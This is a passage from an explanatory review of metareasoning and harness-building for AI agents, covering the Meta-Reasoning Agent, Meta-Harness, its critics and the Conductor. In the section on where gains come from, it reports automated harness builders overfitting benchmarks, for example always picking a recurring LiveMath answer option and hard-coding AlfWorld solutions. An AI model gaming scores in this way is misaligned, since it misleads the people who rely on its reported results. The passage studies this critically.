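On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 71.5 percent and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 58.0 percent. Direct control also beat Codex, by 5.7 points, so that much of the Meta-Reasoning Agent's 13.5-point lead can't come from the four-stage controller. It may come from giving work to a series of fresh workers. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code scored 65.5 percent, slightly more than direct control and 1.7 points less than the Meta-Reasoning Agent.

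Dahal and colleagues switched off both products' built-in tools and gave them the same command line that the workers used. This makes the comparison more even, but the scores may understate what the products can do as sold.

Dahal and colleagues also tested the Recursive Language Model, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced in *Recursive Language Models* for inputs too long for a model's context. It stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code that examines parts of the input and calls further models on them. It scored lower than direct control in all nine of its tests. In eight of them, however, Dahal and colleagues had removed loops, arithmetic and most other programming features, because the agent often solved problems in code, which used none of its budget and which the other two agents couldn't do. The change made the budgets comparable,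 but it also removed much of what the method was built to use.

### Stopping early

All the systems had the same call budget but used different amounts of it. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control used about 18 percent of its 1,200 calls, or roughly 216. The Meta-Reasoning Agent used between 89 and 101 percent, depending on the model. (It can slightly exceed the budget because the harness checks usage only between cycles.) Its 7.8-point gain with GPT-5.5 therefore took about five times as many calls as direct control used.

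Some models seem prone to stopping early. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls per program, although it could take up to 1,000 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 260.

The prompts may also explain part of the difference. On the text tasks, the assess stage's prompt includes the instruction "Default to CONTINUE" and a warning that stopping too soon is a serious risk. On ProgramBench, the evaluate stage may stop only after workers have checked every feature they claim to have built, and it must continue if another worker would add anything. The Direct Control Agent's prompt tells it to finish when the program is ready. A developer could add the stricter rule to that prompt without building a separate controller.

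Scores at smaller budgets show how the two agents use additional calls:

| ProgramBench | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct control | about 64 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Meta-Reasoning Agent | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8, direct control | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8, Meta-Reasoning Agent | 56.6 | 67.2 |

With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent was 6.1 points worse. Dahal and colleagues attribute such results to the overhead of the control stages, which takes time to offset. The four calls per cycle may not fully explain this, because a coding worker uses many calls by itself. The requirement to check finished work could also contribute, since on a small budget it leaves fewer calls for writing the program. The main results all come from the largest budget tested, where this design does best.

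Opus 4.8 also provides the best evidence that a direct controller can keep working without getting much further. Under direct control, it used 376 calls at the smallest budget and 768 at the largest, but its score rose by only 2.6 points, and it did best at the budget in between.

A stronger test would force the direct controller to use its whole budget. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a similar system, MIRA. MIRA's controller reads selected records from the run and writes a work order with an objective, an approach and criteria for success, which a new worker then carries out. On the same set of 30 proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1 percent by itself, while MIRA with GPT-5.5 solved every problem in each of three trials.

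GPT-5.5 and Codex had submitted their proofs much earlier than MIRA. When Samanta and colleagues made both continue until they had written as many tokens as MIRA, most of the gap disappeared. The remaining gap was concentrated in four problems, where GPT-5.5 and Codex mostly extended or repaired their existing proofs, while MIRA more often went back to earlier evidence and tried a different approach.

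This suggests that much of the benefit of a separate controller on proofs comes from getting the model to continue, and a smaller part from better choices about what to do next. The balance may differ on other tasks. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a trained orchestrator scored 51.5, against 42.4 for a single agent that used a similar number of tokens to refine its own answer. Anirudh Goyal is a senior author of both the MIRA and Meta-Reasoning Agent papers, so MIRA is not an independent check. No independent replication seems to have appeared since *Thinking Before Thinking* came out at the end of September 2026.

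Call counts also don't reflect how much compute each call uses. On the longest proofs with Opus 4.8, the Direct Control Agent's history grew to more than a million characters, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent's state stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. A Direct Control Agent call late in such a run may therefore use far more compute than a Meta-Reasoning Agent call, although the Meta-Reasoning Agent makes more calls. The results don't establish which agent uses less compute overall, and Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about tokens or running time.

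### Finding a correct answer and submitting it

An agent can fail because none of its workers ever produces a correct proof. It can also fail because a correct proof is in memory and the controller submits a flawed one instead. The final score is the same in both cases, so Dahal and colleagues graded the intermediate answers as well. They call the share of runs that contain a correct answer **coverage**. **Selection** is the share of those runs in which the agent submits a correct one. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

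> P(correct submission) = coverage × selection

Suppose that 80 of 100 runs contain a correct answer and the agent submits a correct answer in 60 of those 80. Coverage is 80 percent, selection is 75 percent and the success rate is 60 percent. Perfect selection would raise the success rate to 80 percent. To raise it further, the workers would have to solve more problems.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent improved coverage in most settings. The gains were largest with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 20 percentage points on the proofs and 10 on LongCoT-mini. The two agents were about equal with Opus 4.8 on LongCoT-mini.

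Some of this would happen with any agent that makes more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of being correct, 10 attempts give 65 percent coverage and 20 attempts give 88 percent. On the proofs with Gemini, the Meta-Reasoning Agent produced about twice as many worker outputs as direct control. It also gave a worker an earlier output to build on in around ten times as many cases. The coverage figures don't separate the effect of making more attempts from that of building on earlier ones.

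The agent also has to recognize the right answer to submit it. Each worker ends its output by rating its confidence as high, medium or low, and the assess stage gives a separate verdict. Dahal and colleagues compared these two signals by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and measuring how often each signal ranked the correct answer higher. A tie counts as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

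For Gemini's proofs, the workers' confidence scored 0.55 and the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. If workers rated almost everything "high", most pairs would tie, which would explain a score near 0.5. The controller's prompts include a warning that workers tend to give high ratings to answers with subtle errors. The gap between the two scores was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it was almost zero for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

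The controller may have an advantage simply because its assess stage reads the proof afresh and can compare it with other attempts, whereas a worker rates its proof in the same call that produces it. A separate reviewer with no control over the run might do equally well. The Direct Control Agent doesn't record verdicts, so Dahal and colleagues couldn't compare its judgment with the other controller's.

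Better verdicts didn't always lead to better submissions. Both agents usually submit an answer from the end of their longest chain of work, which often contains several candidates. In runs that contained a correct answer, Dahal and colleagues compared the agents' choices with a random pick from these candidates. With GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the Meta-Reasoning Agent beat random choice by 11 percentage points, and direct control beat it by 3. With Gemini on LongCoT-mini, direct control had a slightly larger advantage over random choice, and with Opus 4.8 the two were about equal.

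### Talking itself out of a correct answer

The Meta-Reasoning Agent did better than direct control in every LongCoT-mini subject except chess, where it did worse. Dahal and colleagues looked at a sample of the runs and found that further checking sometimes led the agent to abandon a correct answer, though they describe this analysis as preliminary.

A language model's check can be wrong, unlike a look into a closed box. If the agent already has the right chess move, a mistaken objection can lead it to choose a worse one, so the check can have negative value even if it takes no time or compute. The instruction to continue when in doubt gives the agent more chances to make this mistake.

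Fang and colleagues' search controller has fixed rules to guard against this. The Meta-Reasoning Agent keeps the earlier answer in memory and could still submit it, but only if it identifies that answer as correct.

### Which part of the design helps

The Meta-Reasoning Agent differs from direct control in three main ways: it divides each decision into four stages, carries a short state instead of the full history, and can retrieve old outputs and write notes. Dahal and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, and they acknowledge that their results support the design as a whole, not the need for each stage.

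The short state could account for much of the benefit. Language models often have trouble finding relevant information in very long contexts. Dahal and colleagues suggest that this may be why direct control stops improving, but they didn't test it. A test could give the Direct Control Agent the same short state while still having it make each decision in a single call. If it then matched the Meta-Reasoning Agent, the four stages would be unnecessary.

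The notes also seem useful. On ARC-AGI-2 and LongCoT-mini, the controller reread its own notes 4.4 to 9.8 times on average and worker outputs 1.9 to 3.3 times, counting only those it reread at least once. But Opus 4.8 wrote many notes that it never reread. A short state is also risky because if the controller wrongly dismisses a useful partial proof, later stages may never retrieve it.

On ProgramBench, the state is also a detailed checklist. The assess stage sorts the program's features into working, broken, unchecked and unbuilt, and lists approaches that have failed. Every entry must cite a worker's report or a saved version of the code. The Direct Control Agent's prompt has no such checklist, and adding one might help the agent considerably without any other change.

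*The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) describes a system that engineers at Meta use to add new columns of data to the company's recommendation systems. The system separates control from work, but its controller does not deliberate. In an earlier design, a single agent had all the relevant knowledge, and it confused the conventions of one subsystem with those of another. The team replaced it with 14 specialist agents, each with knowledge of only its own area, and a router that follows the same seven steps for every request. The router checks for duplicates, collects the required information and passes the work to a specialist. Only the specialist uses a language model to reason about the task.

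Their account describes one company's system and isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that keeping contexts separate can help even when the controller makes almost no decisions. The engineers could fix the router's steps in advance because they already knew what adding a column involves. With a proof, nobody knows which lemmas will be hard until a worker tries to prove them.

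## A system that builds the solver: Meta-Harness

Developers usually improve a harness by hand. They read the records of failed runs, guess what went wrong, edit the program and try again. In *Meta-Harness*, Yoonho Lee and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and the company KRAFTON gave this work to a coding agent. Their system builds the harness but takes no part in solving problems after the search.

### How the search works

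Each candidate is a complete harness in a single Python file, typically 100 to 1,000 lines long. The code determines what goes into the model's prompts, what the agent stores, which earlier examples it looks up, and how many model calls it makes. The language model inside the harness stays the same, so the search changes only the program around it.

The search repeats four steps, starting from a few existing harnesses:

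1. The proposer, which is Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, examines the earlier candidates and writes new ones.
2. A quick check removes any candidate that doesn't run.
3. The other candidates attempt a fixed collection of tasks, called the search set, and a separate program scores them.
4. The system saves each candidate's code, scores and full record of its runs in a folder that the proposer can read.

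A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. If developers care about both accuracy and prompt length, the search keeps every harness that no other candidate beats on both.

### What the proposer sees

Earlier systems for improving prompts and code gave the proposing model scores or short summaries, which Lee and colleagues estimate came to at most about 30,000 tokens per step. Testing one harness can produce 10 million tokens of records, far more than fits in a model's context, so Meta-Harness's proposer searches the folders with ordinary file commands. In the search for a coding harness, it read a median of 82 files per round, about half of them earlier code and half records of runs.

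To find out whether the full records help, Lee and colleagues restricted what the proposer could read while it built harnesses for sorting texts into categories. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting harnesses on the search set:

| What the proposer could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries of the runs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
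| Code, scores and full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries added almost nothing, probably because they left out the details that explain a failure.

The log of the coding search shows how the proposer used such details. Its first two candidates each fixed a suspected bug and also rewrote the prompt, and both scored about six points lower than the starting harness. In the third round, the proposer noted that both candidates used the new prompt, which told the agent to clean up after itself, and concluded that the agent was deleting files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, and the next candidate came within 1.1 points of the starting harness. Three more changes to the prompt or the control flow also failed. In the seventh round, the proposer left the prompt and control flow unchanged and only added information at the start of each task, which produced the best result so far.

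This search used Terminal-Bench 2 as its benchmark, which has only 89 tasks, so each task is worth 1.1 points. The smaller differences in score may be due to chance, and the proposer may have attributed some random drops to specific causes.

### What the builder leaves behind

The harness from the seventh round runs one command before the first model call to list the working folder, the available memory, and the installed programming languages and package managers. It then adds this list to the prompt. Agents typically spend their first two to four turns finding out the same things.

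In the starting harness, the model decided during each task whether to check for a particular language, which is a meta-level decision. The builder made that decision once for all tasks, much as Genesereth wanted a compiler to do with control rules.

The harness for mathematics leaves more to be decided during the problem. It looks up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000 and adds a few to the prompt as examples. It first uses keywords to classify the new problem as combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and each class has its own way of choosing examples:

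- For combinatorics, it finds 20 similar problems, removes near-duplicates until eight remain, ranks these by similarity and difficulty, and uses the top three.
- For geometry, it uses one difficult reference problem and the two closest matches.

The proposer created this harness by merging two earlier candidates, one better at geometry and the other better at combinatorics. The deployed solver therefore has a small meta level of its own, which applies a rule the proposer wrote to select a lookup method for each problem.

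### Results on held-out tasks

Lee and colleagues used held-out tasks, which played no part in the search, for text classification and mathematics but not for coding.

In text classification, the model had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from their products. The new harness averaged 48.6 percent on held-out examples, compared with 40.9 percent for ACE, the best human-designed harness. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt as ACE did. Most of the improvement came from criminal charges, where it scored 45 percent and ACE scored 29. On chemistry it did slightly worse than ACE. On nine datasets the search had not used, it averaged 73.1 percent and ACE averaged 70.2.

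The mathematics test used 200 olympiad-level problems and five models:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 34.1% |
| Examples found by shared words | 37.5% |
| Five examples found by similarity of meaning | 38.1% |
| Meta-Harness | 38.8% |

Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, during the search. Excluding that model raises the average gain over using no examples from 4.7 points to about 5.1, so the mistake doesn't weaken their claim that the harness works with other models. A more serious limitation is that a standard lookup method achieves most of the same gain.

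For coding, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to score it. With Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4 percent of them, compared with 74.7 percent for Terminus-KIRA, one of the harnesses the search started from. They argue that the benchmark is too small to split into search and test sets, and that other teams also tune their harnesses on it. To rule out obvious cheating, they checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks. But the search kept the candidate that did best on these tasks, and a lead of 1.7 points is between one and two tasks, so luck could explain it.

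### A forerunner and a simpler case

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) had already used a model to program new agents. The model reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new idea and writes it as a single function. It reviews the design twice to check that the idea is new, then tests the agent on validation tasks and makes up to five attempts to repair errors. Meta-Harness follows the same cycle of proposing, testing and saving, but its proposer can also read the full record of earlier runs.

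*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a narrower problem, preventing illegal moves in text games. In a chess competition, 78 percent of the losses by the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. The researchers had Flash write a program for each of 145 games that checks every move and prompts the model for another if the move is illegal. Each program took an average of 14.5 rounds of revision, and the programs allowed no illegal moves in new test games. With these programs, Flash won 56 percent of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38 percent.

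Lou and colleagues then had the model write programs that play without any model calls. On 16 one-player games, these programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Running them cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Each program can play only the game it was written for.

### Would more attempts do as well?

A search that tests many harnesses also makes many attempts at every task in the search set. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent would do better if it used those attempts to try each task several times and keep the best answer.

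They tested a builder similar to Meta-Harness, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had presented in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Every method could make five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. In one setting, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, it could run the benchmark's tests after each attempt and keep any solution that passed. These are the averages for three models:

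| Method | Agent judges its own work | Tests identify a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Both simple methods beat the builder in both settings. The 79.0 percent figure counts a task as solved if any of the five successive harnesses solved it. The builder's average success rate per attempt was 69.7 percent, so most of its gain came from repeated attempts.

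This comparison is somewhat unfair to a builder, because it divides the computation for the whole search among only 89 tasks. A developer who keeps the harness can use it on thousands of later tasks without repeating the search, whereas making five attempts takes five times the computation on every task. But reusing the harness only helps if it does better on new tasks. When Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose a harness using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34, the average test score was 63.2 percent both before and after the search.

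With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Wang and colleagues also switched off the part of the builder that borrows ideas from public coding agents, to measure only what it learned from feedback. Lin and colleagues had reported a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, but they searched and scored on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of 500 software repairs, their new harness solved 75.6 percent and the starting harness 75.2 percent, though the new one used 12 percent fewer tokens.

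Only part of this criticism applies to Meta-Harness. Its classification and mathematics results come from held-out tasks, and its search found better harnesses than independent proposals did. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare Meta-Harness with making extra attempts at the tasks themselves.

### Where the gains come from

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tested Meta-Harness directly, with 16 combinations of model and benchmark. They divided each gain on the search set into three parts:

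> gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

**Overfitting** is how much worse the new harness performs when a reviewer disables its benchmark-specific shortcuts. **Extra computation** is how much better the starting harness performs when given as much computation as the new one. The **remainder** is an upper limit on real improvement, since the reviewer may have missed some shortcuts.

On average, overfitting accounts for 56 percent of Meta-Harness's gain and extra computation for 14 percent, based on the published results for each combination. Ding and colleagues found similar shares when they included two other builders.

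One of the benchmarks, LiveMath, consists of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions in the search set, one option was that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this was always the right answer. All three builders discovered the pattern and wrote harnesses that choose this option whenever it appears. With the smallest model, the harness from Meta-Harness then correctly answered all 53 new questions that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. A held-out test can't expose this kind of overfitting if the new questions contain the same pattern.

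For the two smallest models, Meta-Harness wrote programs that play AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, without ever calling the model. The programs contain lists of where objects are usually found and recipes for each type of chore. They won every game in the search set and nearly every new one. Ding and colleagues class them as overfitting because they depend on the benchmark's fixed wording and objects. Lou and colleagues presented very similar programs as a success. Whether such a program is a good solver depends on how closely future tasks resemble the ones in the search, and the score doesn't measure that.

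The results were better on SWE-bench, where most of the gain remained after both deductions. Even there, two of the four harnesses did worse than the starting harness on new tasks.

### A reply from the builders

Lee also co-wrote *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tries to stop these searches from overfitting. The revised search allows fewer changes per candidate as it goes on. It rejects code that mentions particular tasks without scoring it, and removes parts of the harness that have stopped helping. It accepts a harness that uses more tokens only if the score rises enough to justify them.

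Xia and colleagues ran both searches on a set of legal tasks. They then tested the harnesses on new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office work:

| Harness | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Meta-Harness did best on the tasks used in its search and kept much of its gain on new tasks of the same kind, but little of that gain carried over to other kinds of work. RRSI gained less than Meta-Harness on the search tasks but more on other tasks. RRSI's harness still used 2.42 million tokens per task, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness, so some of its gain may also come from extra computation.

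Other evidence is more favorable to builders. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent revises its own harness and keeps a change only after checking that nothing else has become worse. Performance on held-out tasks improved for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Both the models and the method differ from those Wang and colleagues used, so it isn't clear which explains the better results.

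Wang and colleagues themselves found a setting where revising the harness helped a lot. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write new tools and notes for itself as it played. But the agent was revising its harness for the game it was playing, using what it had just learned there, which is much closer to metareasoning than to building a solver in advance.

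### Choosing a program and choosing a step

A builder and a meta level both make choices about how to solve problems, but they differ in several ways:

| | Builder | Meta level |
|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | A program for a range of problems | The next step on the current problem |
| Information | Scores and records from past tasks | The state of the current problem |
| Timing | Before the solver is put to use | While the solver is working |
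| Cost | Paid once | Paid on every problem |
| When something unforeseen happens | No longer there | Can change course |

The coding harness illustrates most of these differences. The builder put Python, C, Java and a few other languages on the list of things to check because it inferred from records of past runs that this would save time. Ruby isn't on the list, but if a new task requires it, the model can still decide to check for it during the task. That is a meta-level decision based on the task at hand. The builder can't add Ruby to the list unless someone runs the search again.

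The builder has its own base level and meta level. Its problem is to find a good harness. Writing and testing code is base-level work, and deciding what to try next is meta-level work. When the proposer stopped changing the prompt in the seventh round, it made a meta-level decision about the search. This affected how a later agent would solve the 89 tasks, but it was not a step in solving any of them.

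### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a builder uses 2,000 model calls to find a harness that saves 5 calls on every problem. The saving covers the search after:

> 2,000 / 5 = 400 problems

For a developer who expects 100 problems, the search would use 1,500 more calls than it saved, but for one who expects 10,000, it would save a net 48,000. A meta level doesn't need a minimum number of problems to be worthwhile, because it uses and saves calls on the same problem. If it uses 3 calls to save 5, it saves a net 2 calls from the first problem, but the saving per problem never rises above that.

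The threshold can be much higher in practice. The search by Lin and colleagues ran for ten rounds, with at least two attempts at each of 89 tasks per round, for a total of at least 1,780 attempts. The resulting harness used 12 percent fewer tokens on software repairs. If an attempt during the search used about as many tokens as an ordinary repair, the harness would need nearly 15,000 repairs to save as many tokens as those attempts used. This estimate leaves out the tokens used to analyze the runs and write new harnesses.

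Many harnesses that a search produces use more computation than the ones they replace. Such a harness can never make up for the calls or tokens used in the search, so the developer has to decide whether better answers are worth both the search and the extra computation each time the harness runs.

### When the problems change

Suppose method X solves 80 percent of the problems in the search set and method Y solves the other 20 percent. A builder that has to pick one method will pick X. A selector examines each problem first and picks the right method 95 percent of the time. If the mix of problems later reverses, the results are:

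| | 80% of problems suit X | 20% of problems suit X |
|---|---|---|
| Always use X | 80% solved | 20% solved |
| Selector | 95% solved | 95% solved |

The developer could run the search again after the change and switch to Y, which would solve 80 percent. But someone would first have to notice that the problems had changed, and the solver would fail on most of them in the meantime.

The selector's result stays the same only if it is equally accurate on both kinds of problem. Suppose it is right on 98 percent of the problems that suit X and 83 percent of those that suit Y. It solves 95 percent of the original mix but only 86 percent after the reversal. A builder who tuned the selector on a search set of mostly X problems could easily end up with this result. The selector would also fail on a new kind of problem that neither method can solve.

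Examining each problem also takes computation. Even if it took none, always using X would be better on the original mix if the selector were right less than 80 percent of the time.

### Rice's algorithm selection problem

John Rice gave a general description of such choices in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1976). His model has four parts:

- a set of **problems**
- a set of **features** that a program can measure on each problem
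- a set of **algorithms**
- a measure of **performance** for each algorithm on each problem

The task is to find a rule that maximizes performance by selecting an algorithm based on a problem's features. Rice also considered picking a single algorithm for a whole class of problems, which means choosing between always using X and always using Y.

The mathematics harness fits Rice's model closely. Its features are keywords, its algorithms are four methods of looking up examples, and its performance is the share of problems the language model solves. Meta-Harness produced the lookup methods and the list of keywords as well as the selection rule. Rice regarded the choice of features as one of the most important and least understood parts of the problem. Here, if a geometry problem contains none of the expected keywords, the harness will use the wrong lookup method.

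### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian described the builder's aim in more general terms in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Instead of asking what an ideal agent would do at each moment, they asked which program would do best on a given machine:

> best program = the program with the highest expected utility in environment *E*, among all the programs that machine *M* can run

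They illustrated this with a simple model of a mail-sorting facility. Suppose one letter arrives every second, and the machine misses any letter that arrives while it is busy. One program reads addresses with 99 percent accuracy but takes two seconds per letter. Another is 95 percent accurate and takes half a second. The slower program reads only every other letter, so it sorts 49.5 percent of the mail correctly. The faster one reads every letter and sorts 95 percent correctly, so it is the better program for this machine.

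Because the designer chooses the program in advance, the agent avoids the regress of deciding how long to decide. The designer can still face the same regress when deciding how long to search for a better program.

Lee and colleagues define their goal in almost the same way, as the harness with the highest expected reward for a fixed model and a given range of tasks. Russell and Subramanian could prove some of their programs optimal because they studied simple machines and environments, whereas Meta-Harness only finds the program that scores best on the search set among the few dozen it tests.

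A bounded-optimal program should include a meta level only if metareasoning improves its choices enough to justify the time it takes. In AlfWorld, where the chores follow fixed patterns, programs with ready-made procedures won nearly every game without calling a model. The mathematics problems were more varied, and for these the search chose a harness that examines each problem before selecting a method.

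## Systems on both sides of the split: trained controllers, self-rewriting agents and learned optimizers

A builder works before a problem arrives, and a meta level works while the agent is solving it. Some systems don't fit neatly into either category, because the builder produces a meta level or because the builder and the solver are the same program.

### A meta-level policy learned in advance

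Suppose a rover on another planet is aiming its spectrometer at a rock when it receives a request to explore nearby terrain. The rover could work out a new schedule immediately, postpone the request or refuse it. Scheduling uses time that the rover could have spent examining rocks.

Raja and Lesser, in *A Framework for Meta-level Control in Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), use this example to introduce agents that must decide how much to deliberate. Scheduling and negotiating with other rovers are the base level here, since the meta level decides when to do them and how much effort to put in. When a new task arrives, the meta level can choose to:

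- drop the task
- put it on a list for later
- pick a ready-made schedule, which takes 2 units of time
- run a detailed scheduler on the new task or on all the tasks, which takes 4 to 18 units
- gather more information for 2 units, then choose among the other options

Making the choice takes 1 unit. Raja and Lesser kept this amount small so that the agent wouldn't also have to deliberate about its meta-level decisions.

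They described the agent's situation with 11 features, such as the value of the new task and the tightness of its deadline. Each feature has up to four values, which allows about 4 million combinations, but only a few thousand occur in practice. The agent learns what to do in each situation as follows:

1. It makes random meta-level choices in 3,000 simulated runs.
2. A program counts how often each choice in each situation led to each new situation, and how much utility followed.
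3. The program treats these figures as a Markov decision process, the model that Hay and colleagues later applied to single computations, and calculates the best choice for every situation.
4. The deployed agent identifies its situation and makes the stored choice.

The first three steps are the builder's work, and collecting the runs took about 150 hours. The last step is the meta level's work.

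Raja and Lesser compared the learned policy with rules that they had written by hand, using information about which tasks were likely to arrive:

| Arrival of tasks | Deadlines | Utility, learned policy | Utility, written rules | Time spent on control, learned policy | Time spent on control, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | 207.7 | 205.5 | 18% | 20% |
| Low | Medium | 140.3 | 135.1 | 7% | 10% |
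| Medium | Tight | 155.6 | 117.3 | 18% | 25% |
| High | Tight | 160.7 | 124.8 | 27% | 35% |

The gains in utility were statistically significant only with tight deadlines. Part of the benefit came from planning ahead. In the first environment, a policy that considered only the immediate reward earned less (185.2), for much the same reason that a meta-greedy agent can stop thinking too soon.

The four environments are favorable cases. Raja and Lesser had tried their written rules in 27 environments, and meta-level control helped in eight, including these four. They also trained a separate policy for each environment. If tasks began arriving twice as fast, the deployed rover would keep making choices that suited the old rate until someone retrained it.

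### The Conductor

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller called the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to direct much larger ones. The controller in the Meta-Reasoning Agent, by contrast, has no special training for its role.

For each problem, the Conductor reasons briefly in text and then writes a workflow of up to five steps. One of the problems is to count the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the whole list. The Conductor's workflow for it has two steps:

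| Step | Worker | Instruction | Earlier answers the worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write the algorithm in Python | All |

The Conductor writes the last three columns as lists. Software then sends each instruction to its worker in turn and returns the final worker's output as the answer. The workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models, one of which the Conductor could use with or without extended reasoning.

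Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning. For each problem, it wrote 64 workflows, and each workflow earned a reward:

- 0 if the software couldn't read the lists
- 0.5 if the workflow ran but gave a wrong answer
- 1 if the answer was right

The training method compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

> advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

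Suppose 16 of the 64 workflows give the right answer and the other 48 run but give a wrong one. The average reward is 0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.217. Each successful workflow has an advantage of 1.73, and each unsuccessful one −0.58. Training then makes the Conductor more likely to write workflows like the successful ones. If all 64 succeed, every advantage is zero, so the Conductor learns nothing from the problem.

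Training the Conductor took 200 rounds of 256 workflows each, or 51,200 workflows in total. The trained Conductor uses an average of three steps per workflow. If the average was the same during training, training required about 150,000 calls to the workers.

The Conductor's reward doesn't include the cost of these calls, so it can't adjust to a user who wants a cheaper answer the way Fang and colleagues' controller adjusts to its remaining budget. The Conductor still learned to write shorter workflows for easier tasks. It typically used two workers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and three or four on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

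### How much the Conductor adds

Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor both with strict limits on the workers' reasoning and without them. The table gives average scores on new questions from the four benchmarks used in training. The second row is calculated from the published results for each benchmark:

| Workers' reasoning | Best single model | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, with at most 4,096 tokens per call | 64.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 72.4 |
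| Extended | 79.4 (GPT-5) | 80.5 |

The Conductor's lead falls from 8.2 points to 1.1 when the workers can reason at length. Much of its advantage in the first setting may therefore come from letting the workers reason about the problem several times. Extra tokens don't explain the whole advantage, because Gemini scored only 67.6 with five times the token limit.

With extended reasoning, the Conductor also led on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Its clearest lead was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where it scored 87.5 percent and Gemini scored 84.8. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, it led GPT-5 by less than one problem.

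The Conductor used less computation than some rival methods. In the restricted setting, it scored 72.4 at 2.4 cents per question, while Mixture-of-Agents, which combines answers from several models, scored 62.1 at 4.9 cents. Nielsen and colleagues write that only one rival had a lower inference cost than the Conductor, but their cost table lists two. The second, MasRouter, scored 56.9 at 1.3 cents.

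A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to choose the same workers as the larger one but scored lower. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions to the workers. Selecting a worker is therefore only part of the controller's job, as it was for the Meta-Reasoning Agent, whose workers depend on the controller for context.

The basic Conductor in effect builds a small program for each problem, making all its decisions before any worker has responded. If the first worker proposes a bad algorithm, the Conductor can't replace the second step.

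A second version of the Conductor can assign a step to itself, in which it reads the results so far and either writes another workflow or returns the answer. This raised its score on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, or about three more problems out of 148. GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on these problems, so the Conductor gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini. No builder could have told it about GPT-5's weakness here in advance, because that information came from the workers' attempts at the problem.

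### Trinity and Fugu

Sakana AI, the Japanese company that developed the Conductor, has also trained controllers that choose one step at a time. In *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model with 0.6 billion parameters selects a larger model at each turn and gives it one of three roles: planning, working on the solution or checking it. The run ends when a checker accepts the answer or the turns run out. Trinity scored 86.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, although training adjusted fewer than 20,000 parameters.

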